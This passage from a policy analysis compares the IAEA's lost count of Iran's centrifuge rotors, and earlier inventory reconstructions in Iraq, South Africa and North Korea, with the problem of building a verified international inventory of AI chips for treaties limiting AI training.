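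The last resort was to estimate what Iraq had been able to make. In July 1998 international experts concluded that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines but could neither make nor assemble the gyroscopes for guidance. That implied Iraq could have built few complete missiles, although it had kept some imported gyroscopes until late 1995.

An Iraqi inventory of destroyed missiles listed seven that Iraq had made itself. Iraq said these had been training missiles, but it gave UNSCOM no document to confirm this, and inspectors found no remains of them. In a reply that the United Nations circulated in 1997, Iraq insisted that it had never succeeded in making missiles and that its four flight tests, three of which had failed, had used Russian-made parts.

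The doubt affected what governments believed. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported at the time that UNSCOM thought Iraq still had between five and twelve operational missiles. Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, records the defence secretary, George Robertson, saying that Iraq might have hidden a small number. He cited Iraq's production of components as one reason, although UNSCOM had by then accounted for all but two of the imported missiles.

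After 2003 the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991. The inspectors' unanswered questions had mostly reflected a lack of proof. UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, had said before the war that only a few of its unresolved issues involved evidence that conflicted with Iraq's account.

### What Iran's rotors lack

These cases suggest that inspectors can rebuild an inventory years later when they have evidence not created by the inspected state. That evidence came from nuclear material and foreign suppliers, and how much of it inspectors could use depended mainly on the state's cooperation.

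| Inventory | Cooperation | Traces in the items | Supplier's records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African HEU | Extensive | Isotopes in the uranium | Incomplete | Consistent balance, with a margin of error |
| North Korean plutonium | Refused at the decisive point | Isotopes in the plutonium and waste | None | Declaration disproved, amount unknown |
| Iraq's imported missiles | Partial and often misleading | Numbered engine parts | Deliveries and serial numbers | 817 of 819 accounted for |
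| Iraq's own engines | Partial and often misleading | Mostly unidentifiable metal | Some foreign components | No reliable balance |
| Iran's rotors since February 2021 | Withheld as of November 2022 | None in unused rotors | None for finished rotors | Open |

Unused rotors have no equivalent of the isotopes that help inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. Making a carbon-fibre tube leaves no depleted uranium from which inspectors could calculate how many tubes were made, and nothing in the tube decays in a way that would show when it was made. A rotor that has enriched uranium will carry traces of it, but these cannot show how many other rotors the same workshop made. The 1992 report on the South African inspections calculates uranium balances for two enrichment plants. It also describes an abandoned centrifuge programme that had used aluminium, steel and carbon fibre, but for the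 quantity of rotors it says only that the team saw "a number of rotors".

Inspectors could trace Iraq's engines by comparing the numbers on them with a list from outside the country. The IAEA may be able to do something similar for Iran's older stock. If inspectors find an IAEA number on a broken tube, they can remove that tube from the account with some confidence. Tubes that Iran made after February 2021 have no IAEA numbers, and any serial numbers on them come from Iran.

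Iran makes its own centrifuge rotors, so the IAEA can't get a count from a foreign supplier. When a state buys equipment, the seller's delivery list, which chip companies also keep, sets the total that the state has to account for. Suppliers of materials could at best help set an upper limit on the number of rotors Iran made. Even with good delivery records, inspectors would still have to verify losses. UNSCOM knew that Iraq had received 35 turbo pumps but could not confirm what had become of them. The IAEA has a similar problem with the centrifuges destroyed in the April 2021 explosion at Natanz.

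Iran could still choose to cooperate as fully as South Africa did. It would be better placed than Iraq in one way, because Iraq had melted much of the evidence, while inspectors could count any rotors Iran still has and chooses to show them. But South Africa's openness persuaded inspectors partly because they could check its records against the uranium. For the months without cameras in Iran, inspectors would mainly be comparing Iranian records with other Iranian records.

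Such agreement misled UNSCOM in Iraq. It had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value and reported some positive conclusions about Iraq's compliance. It had to revise those conclusions after August 1995, when Hussein Kamal, a general who had overseen the weapons programmes, left Iraq and the government handed over a large cache of documents it had withheld. UNSCOM had the right to enter any site, demand any record and interview any official, which gave it far broader powers than the IAEA had in Iran. Yet after more than seven years of inspections, it still could not determine how many missile engines Iraq had made.

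## The unknown number of centrifuges, 2023 to November 2026

In Iran, the IAEA had none of UNSCOM's powers and had to negotiate for every camera. On 4 March 2023 Grossi and Eslami agreed on a joint statement in Tehran. As in September 2021, they did so only a few hours before a board meeting, which France, Germany and the United Kingdom pointed out in the UK government's *Safeguards agreement with Iran E3 statement to the IAEA*. Iran offered more information for the uranium investigation and agreed to some monitoring. Officials settled the details on 14 March. On 2 and 3 May the IAEA put cameras back in the Esfahan workshops where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows.

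### Cameras without recordings

By then Esfahan had gone almost 11 months without cameras, and the new ones covered only one location. Until June 2022 the IAEA had also had cameras in the rotor workshop at Natanz, in the centrifuge stores and at the test sites, but cameras did not return to any of those places.

Iran also kept the recordings, as it had since February 2021. In September 2023 the IAEA wrote that it had installed the cameras "without having access to the data".

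Even immediate access would not have restored the count. Suppose the film had shown that the Esfahan workshops made 300 rotor tubes in a month. Inspectors could have counted those 300, but they would not have known whether Iran had 5,000 tubes or 8,000 when the cameras came on. If Iran had then shown them 5,300, they could not have told whether that was all of them.

In May 2023 the IAEA therefore told Iran that the cameras would be effective only once the agency again had a satisfactory understanding of the whole inventory, including the tubes and bellows inside finished centrifuges. It called access to the recordings, old and new, "indispensable". If Iran ever released the new recordings, inspectors could still work out what Esfahan had made from May 2023 onwards. Grossi told the board in June of some progress, "but not as much as I had hoped".

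In November 2024, eighteen months after the cameras were installed at Esfahan, the IAEA listed when it had last verified each of Iran's commitments under the JCPOA. The date for the manufacture of centrifuge components was still February 2021.

### From "considerable challenges" to a permanent loss

In September 2022 the IAEA warned that "considerable challenges would remain". That November the IAEA (2022) expected a "significant impact" on its ability to recover continuity of knowledge. By 31 May 2023 it had concluded that even if Iran resumed all its commitments, the agency "would not be able to re-establish continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would have to set a new baseline.

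The IAEA had also become more specific about the likely error. In November 2022 it had written that activity might be "significantly different", but now it could not rule out that production had been "significantly higher".

In August 2024 the IAEA (2024) stated as a fact that it "has lost continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges. On 19 November 2024 it added the clause "which it will not be possible to restore". The only reason it gave was that it had gone more than three and a half years without monitoring. Albright and colleagues found the same words in the IAEA's February 2025 report. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) quotes the September 2025 version, in which the IAEA wrote that it "will not be able to restore" the lost knowledge.

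The IAEA's position had changed in substance by May 2023, before the November 2024 clause that attracted attention. In the earlier statement, the IAEA had already judged that Iran's full cooperation would not be enough. It later dropped the conditional wording about a return to the JCPOA, which had become unlikely.

The loss is permanent only in the sense that a single unrecorded period ends continuity of knowledge, even if inspectors can still reconstruct other periods. In May 2023 the IAEA still thought it might reach a satisfactory understanding of the months its equipment had recorded, but not of the months when no camera was running. For enriched uranium, the IAEA wrote in September 2025 that the loss of continuity "urgently needs to be addressed", which implies that it still hoped to restore continuity. Inspectors who regain access to uranium can weigh it, analyse it and compare the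 result with the last verified amount.

### The machines that inspectors could see

Inspectors kept counting centrifuges in the enrichment plants until June 2025. The table compares the IAEA's count of 23 May 2023 with the cascades that Albright and colleagues list for February 2025. It covers only the advanced models (all those after the IR-1) at the two main plants.

| Plant and model | Cascades, May 2023 | Cascades, February 2025 | Machines added |
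|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, IR-2m | 21 | 39 | 3,132 |
| Natanz, IR-4 | 4 | 18 | 2,388 |
| Natanz, IR-6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fordow, IR-6 | 2 | 10 | 1,328 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 6,848 |

The last column assumes 174 machines in a cascade, except at Fordow and in six of the new IR-4 cascades, which had 166.

Iran had added about 75 machines a week over 91 weeks, five to seven times the pace officials reported for Karaj in autumn 2021. It had expanded production, drawn on machines it already had, or both. If it had expanded production, any upper limit on unrecorded output that inspectors based on the 2022 workshops would be far too low.

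Iran installed the centrifuges in bursts, so it must at times have had many machines in storage. From late May to late August 2023, inspectors saw only one more complete cascade at the two plants. If the workshops had been making 75 machines a week, they would have made about 975 in those 13 weeks, and about 800 would have gone into storage unobserved.

Iran's plans are another hint of the number. On 22 November 2024 it told the IAEA that it would install 18 more IR-4 cascades at Natanz and a single cascade of 1,152 IR-6 machines, about 4,140 centrifuges in all. By February 2025 it had installed six of the IR-4 cascades.

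Estimates of how many centrifuges Iran had installed just before the June 2025 war are similar. Iran International reported that the IAEA counted 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 machines. The institute put the total closer to 22,000, including about 14,700 advanced machines, some 1,350 more than in February. If Iran installed all of those 1,350 under its November 2024 plans, it still needed roughly 1,800 more to complete the plans when the bombing began. It may have had these in storage or not yet built them.

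As Albright and colleagues point out, no such count was possible for machines that Iran had put in storage or at an undeclared site.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The targets included the places where Iran made centrifuges. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the IAEA as saying that the strikes hit a building in Tehran where Iran had made and tested advanced rotors, and two at Karaj where it had made other components. A few days later, Grossi announced in the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025) that a centrifuge workshop in Esfahan, where the IAEA had once had cameras, had also been hit.

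The attacks may also have destroyed evidence. The recordings from 2021 and 2022 were under seal where the cameras had been, including at Esfahan, Natanz and the Tehran Research Centre. Unless Iran had moved them, some were at bombed sites. Recordings from the cameras installed in 2023 may have been at bombed sites too.

The power had failed at Natanz, and a centrifuge that loses power at full speed can crash. Grossi told the BBC that the machines installed there had "in great probability" been "severely damaged if not destroyed altogether", as the Saudi Gazette reported. On 26 June he said that the centrifuges at Fordow were "no longer operational" (Washington Examiner's *Centrifuges at Iran’s Fordow ‘no longer operational,’ Grossi says* (2025)). He was relying on satellite images and what the IAEA already knew of the plants, since no inspector had been back.

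In September the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the almost 22,000 installed centrifuges, along with Iran's ability to make more. The conclusion about installed centrifuges rests on a good count of the machines and visible damage to the plants, but the one about manufacturing can cover only workshops that outsiders know about. An undeclared set of winding machines would not appear in the IAEA's reports or on a target list.

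The strikes made the old gap more important. Before June 2025, 500 hidden machines would have added about 2 per cent to Iran's installed total. If the institute is right that none of the installed machines still works, those 500 would now be Iran's entire working stock. The institute stopped publishing its estimate of how quickly Iran could make weapon-grade uranium because, it wrote, any figure would need "unsubstantiated speculation" about centrifuges that survived, including ones Iran had made but not yet deployed.

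A new baseline also became harder to set. Under the JCPOA, inspectors had confirmed each failure before Iran could remove a machine. Now they would have to verify the loss of some 22,000 machines, many of them underground. They could compare the casings left in the halls with their last count before the war, but they would have to open the casings and look for the remains to confirm that the rotors had broken inside.

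### No figure for the board

On 20 November 2025 the board asked Grossi to include "the inventories of centrifuges and related equipment" in his regular reports on Iran. It also told him to report on six Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010, under which Iran has to suspend all enrichment-related work. The same day, Iran ended the agreement on new inspection procedures that it had signed with Grossi in Cairo in September.

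The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva where Grossi advised on verification. The IAEA stopped its work in Iran. In early March it saw on satellite images that the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz were damaged. This second war made the centrifuge count little worse, because the IAEA had not been able to count any centrifuges in Iran since the previous June.

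The IAEA answered the board in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June. It said it "cannot provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges" and does not know whether Iran has stopped making, assembling and testing them. It attributed this to its lack of access to the workshops since February 2021. In that explanation it did not mention the bombing, although the bombing had ended its last partial count.

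On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the underlying finding of non-compliance concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran's silence about its rotors could hardly have led to such a finding, because the safeguards agreement does not require Iran to declare them.

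Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, rejected the resolution as "fundamentally irrelevant" and blamed the American and Israeli attacks for any lack of compliance (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The attacks explain why Iran closed the bombed plants to inspectors in 2025, but not the missing centrifuge data, which Iran had already withheld for more than four years. To justify withholding that data, Iran relies on its older argument that the monitoring was voluntary.

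The referral is unlikely to bring inspectors back soon. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that two days before the vote, Grossi said Iran had told the IAEA it would not cooperate until there was a wider political agreement. Iran, China and Russia also argued that the IAEA no longer had a legal basis even to report on Iran's activities.

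The IAEA sent its next quarterly report to member states confidentially on 13 November 2026. Press accounts focus on uranium and on the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" that it had still not seen the plant. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

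Grossi suggested that inspectors could return through gradual technical steps (Libnanews' *Iran* (2026)). Iran had so far let them into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which has no centrifuges, so the IAEA had no new evidence to improve on its June statement.

The Isfahan plant matters for the centrifuge count because Iran would have needed machines to equip it. In September 2025, the institute thought Iran had probably not installed any there. If Iran had already made them, they were in a store the IAEA could not see and were not among the 22,000 in the bombed halls.

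### How much the gap matters

Albright and colleagues, who have made the fullest case for concern, had warned of a hidden enrichment plant. By March 2025 such a plant could be small, because Iran already had uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and enriching to that level is most of the work of reaching weapon grade.

They estimated that Fordow, with 1,660 IR-6 centrifuges and 1,044 IR-1s, could make the first 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in less than a week. If output falls in proportion to the number of machines, two IR-6 cascades with 332 centrifuges in total would need less than six weeks. Iran added about twenty times that many advanced centrifuges at its two main plants between May 2023 and February 2025, so a 5 per cent error in a count of its production would have been enough to hide a militarily useful plant.

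A secret enrichment plant would have needed uranium as well as centrifuges, however, and until June 2025 this was a strong reason to worry less about the gap. Shortly before the strikes, the IAEA had confirmed that all of Iran's enrichment activities remained under safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Inspectors were also quick to notice irregularities in the declared plants. In January 2023 they found that Iran had connected two cascades at Fordow differently from what it had declared, and their samples contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent. The IAEA accepted Iran's explanation for the particles, checked the plant's inventory that spring and found no sign that Iran had diverted declared material. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to divert uranium that inspectors were monitoring or process undeclared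 ore in secret.

That argument is much weaker now that the IAEA can no longer verify Iran's uranium. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing began, but it cannot say how much survives or where it is. A reliable centrifuge count would have been the natural second safeguard, since inspectors who could account for every rotor could still rule out a hidden enrichment plant.

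A secret plant would also need people who can install cascades, maintain the vacuum and run the centrifuges without crashing them. This would slow Iran down, but it is a weak obstacle because Iran had almost 16,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in February 2025, and many of the staff who ran them have had no plant to run since that June. Skilled workers may be more useful as a source of information, since foreign intelligence agencies can watch them. In September 2026 President Trump claimed that "We know everybody that's moving at Pickaxe", a fortified mountain site near Natanz, and threatened to bomb it. Outsiders cannot check the claim, and it covers only a site that the United States already suspects.

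Sceptics can also point out that nobody has shown that Iran diverted any centrifuges. After February 2021 it installed thousands of machines where inspectors could count them, which suggests that it wanted the world to see its capacity. Libnanews similarly argues that being unable to verify uranium is a failure of control and doesn't prove diversion.

This is a good reason not to assume that a hidden stock exists, but it is weak evidence that none does. For most of the period there were no inspectors or usable recordings that could have revealed a diversion, and Iran could have installed most of its output openly and hidden the rest.

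The lack of evidence for a hidden plant is a serious objection to a military strike on a suspected one. For governments negotiating a new agreement, the problem is that the IAEA could not tell them whether Iran had declared all its centrifuges.

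## Counting the world's AI chips

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would not know whether the other side had declared all its chips, just as the IAEA does not know whether Iran has declared all its centrifuges. No international inventory of AI chips exists, though researchers and campaigners have drafted proposals for agreements that would create one. The best public figures are estimates, such as those in *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

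### Why the proposals start from hardware

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks or months. The finished model, the code and the data are all easy to copy or move. Chips are physical objects that need buildings, electricity and cooling, so inspectors have a better chance of finding them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for using chips to check compliance with rules on AI training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how each snapshot was produced. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could amass a large number of untracked chips. The rest of the scheme depends on this monitoring, because inspectors can collect snapshots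 only from chips they know about.

A month later, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) listed the problems that AI treaties would probably share with nuclear arms control. One was verifying nationwide inventories of items with both civilian and military uses. Baker expected states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear arms because they gave AI security a lower priority, but thought this might change.

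*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a state declares and ruling out undeclared activity. To rule out undeclared activity, inspectors would have to account for all use of known data centres and establish that nobody had hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The paper describes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. But inspectors have to find a chip before they can attach a tap or a meter to it, so for hidden chips the human sources and the count of chips matter most.

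How complete the count has to be depends on the limit it supports. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on the number of operations in a training run. The lowest ceiling, in a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025), is 10^24 operations. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If 1,000 of them ran at a third of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would perform

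1,000 × 10^15 × 1/3 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

That is nearly three times the ceiling. Two other proposals put the ceiling at 10^27, which about 350,000 H100s would reach over the same period. An inventory that missed 10,000 chips would be useless for enforcing the lowest ceiling but might be good enough to enforce the highest.

### What a baseline would contain

The IAEA's ledger for centrifuge parts works for chips with little change:

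present stock = chips already sold + new production − retirements

An inventory would also have to record each chip's location and owner. The IAEA did not need to record owners, because every rotor belonged to Iran. But an AI chip may belong to an American company, be located in Malaysia and be rented over the internet by a Chinese customer, so a complete inventory might have to record the user as well.

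Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, and six include production tracking. Three would also send inspectors into chip factories. One of those three, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines factory inspections with a registry, satellite images and monitoring of electricity use.

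The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most demanding. It would move chips into monitored facilities, start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the aim is to locate all but trivially small chip clusters. The same paper notes that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so a rule on how people use models would need a nearly complete count.

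Inspectors could start counting chips before more advanced verification technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access, such as visits to data centres, can often stand in for technical methods that do not yet exist. For example, an inspector can already check the chips in a rack against a list of serial numbers.

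New production is the easiest entry to fill in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from manufacture to destruction. It cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

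With so few suppliers, inspectors could also check one record against another. If a chip model needs eight stacks of memory and the memory makers shipped eight million stacks for it, the processor company cannot have made more than a million of those chips. Inspectors in Iran could compare rotor tubes with bellows in the same way, but Iran made both, whereas the chip and memory figures would come from different companies, often in different countries.

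For chips already sold, inspectors would have to begin with declarations and sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters the registry, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. But a chip they miss then can stay hidden for as long as it works.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a way to test whether listed chips are still where they should be. They wrote it for American export controls but think the methods could also serve an international agreement. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a share f of the listed chips is missing, the chance that n requests include at least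 one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 300 requests have a 95 per cent chance of including a missing one, whether the owner has 30,000 chips or a million. For the same chance of catching an owner who has lost only 1,000 out of a million, BIS would need about 3,000 requests. Having more chips therefore does not make a list much harder to check. But the test, like a count of rotor tubes, would not reveal anything the owner had left off the list.

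Inspectors would also have to check chips reported as retired, as the IAEA did with failed centrifuges. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, a world stock equivalent to 20 million H100s would lose about 90,000 a year. If inspectors accepted reports of broken chips without seeing them, owners could remove that many from the inventory without raising suspicion.

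### What is known about the stock

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, so one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the first published total, more than 15 million, to 8 January 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten use a later figure of 20.2 million. They describe this as a number of chips, but it is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch treats 660,000 H100-equivalents as about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a similar total of about 22 million.

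The unit is useful for comparing computing power but awkward for inspectors, who have to count chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. A registry would need a serial number for each of the 800,000 chips.

The totals are also rough. Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and most of Epoch's 90 per cent ranges span a factor of about two. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia, which has published some shipment figures, and least confident about Amazon's own chips. The totals cover five designers and do not subtract retired chips.

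Using customs records and data on Chinese production, Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. It also estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world total. A treaty inspector could therefore cover most of the stock by getting accurate records from these five American companies.

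The rest would be much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown, and has no comprehensive breakdown of the 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these chips, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

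Far less is publicly known about where the chips are. Epoch has identified facilities holding 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

Inspectors could search for the rest by satellite, since data centres need conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 needs cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. On these figures, satellites could miss a cluster large enough to exceed the lowest proposed ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that satellites could miss even a site with 100,000 if its owner tried to hide it. They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies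 may do better than public researchers.

### How many chips have been smuggled

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have evaded the restrictions, and attempts to estimate how many chips they moved show how hard it is to reconstruct an inventory afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The estimate combines the results of two methods.

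For the first, Epoch listed alleged cases of diversion from indictments and press reports. The cases range from six chips moved by a college student to about 80,000 in one involving the server maker Super Micro, and total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and reporters had found between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 per cent, so each known chip represents four diverted chips at the median and ten at the low end. The result was about 530,000.

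The second method starts from the Chinese black market. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers and arrived at an estimate of about 700,000 chips.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
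| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, based its figure on one from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch borrowed that think tank's model of the black market. The detection rate is also close to a guess. Epoch chose it partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nothing shows that chip smugglers are caught about as often as people who commit those crimes. Epoch adds that averaging its two methods narrows the range, so 290,000 to 1.6 million is probably too narrow.

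About nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases. One is the Super Micro indictment, which concerns servers worth $2.5 billion, though prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is what an inspector would get by subtracting a physical count from delivery records. It is a good reason to ask Megaspeed where the rest are, but it does not show that they went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

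The low and high ends of Epoch's range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost four times the number needed to exceed even the 10^27 ceiling in 100 days. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which would make a single training run of that size difficult, but an inventory based on such estimates could not rule one out.

### Laws that would require tracking

American law already gives BIS some of the data for an inventory. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips an exporter sent and to whom. But as Avellar and Grunewald explain, these records show total shipments over time, not what a data centre holds now. Only foreign data centres with a special authorisation must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

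The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several kinds, including location checks by software and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner could prepare for a visit. The objection is sound, since an owner with enough warning could borrow chips to replace missing ones.

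Location checks by software use the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends a coded question to a chip, and the chip answers with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time / 2

If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip seem farther away, which would raise suspicion. Avellar and Grunewald describe more serious tricks, such as sending the signal over unusually fast private lines or taking control of the trusted server. The method works only while the chip is running and connected to a network, so it cannot locate chips stored in a warehouse.

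The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for chips in working data centres.

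The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Both chambers still had to vote on the final package.

Even if it passes, the act will not create an international inventory. It covers only exports, so it leaves out the chips that American companies use at home, which are most of the world's stock, and the chips that China makes for itself. The reports would go to the American government, and China would have no way to check them and little reason to trust them as the baseline for a treaty.

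### Chips and rotors as things to count

An inspector counting chips would have better production records than the IAEA ever had in Iran, but would have to verify a much larger and more scattered stock.

| | Iran's rotors | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes them | Iranian workshops, possibly including undeclared ones | A few companies, mostly outside the countries that buy the chips |
| Records held elsewhere | Some purchases of materials | Sales, deliveries and customs data |
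| Identification | IAEA numbers on tubes declared before February 2021 | Serial numbers and, in advanced models, a secret key |
| Known stock | About 22,000 installed centrifuges in June 2025 | About 20 million H100-equivalents |
| Resale | None known | Distributors, small resellers and smugglers |

Sellers' records are the largest advantage. They let UN inspectors account for nearly all the missiles that Iraq had imported, and they could help count AI chips too, because most countries import them. China is the main exception, since Huawei designs its own AI chips. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count those, much as the IAEA needed access to the workshop at Karaj.

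Inspectors can also verify a chip's identity electronically, which they cannot do with a rotor. American prosecutors allege that smugglers in the Super Micro case set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. Copied stickers may get through a visual check, but a dummy cannot pass a cryptographic test that requires the real chip's secret key. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers to screen the chips and then powering some of them up to confirm their identity.

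In Iran, the IAEA always knew whom to ask about a missing rotor, but resale makes chips harder to follow. Nvidia sells some directly and others through server builders and a few large distributors, which pass them on to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing every sale through this network is not feasible. The manufacturer's delivery list would show how many chips exist, but after two or three sales there may be no record of who owns a particular one.

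The accuracy inspectors need also differs. Two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges would be 332 machines, or about 1.5 per cent of the centrifuges Iran had installed in June 2025. Enforcing the 10^27 ceiling would be about as demanding, because inspectors would have to notice 350,000 missing H100s, or 1.7 per cent of the world's stock. With a ceiling of 10^24, they would have to notice about 350, or roughly 0.002 per cent, and no public estimate is nearly that accurate.

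Rapid growth in production could make the old, uncounted stock less important. Epoch estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and every new chip went into a registry, chips sold before the registry began would make up about 40 per cent of the world's computing power after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. A hidden cluster of these older chips would then be small compared with the largest declared clusters, although it could still exceed a fixed ceiling. But two of the eight proposals would also cap chip production, so chips sold before the agreement would remain a large part of the world's computing power for as long as they worked.

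## What an interruption would do to a count of AI chips

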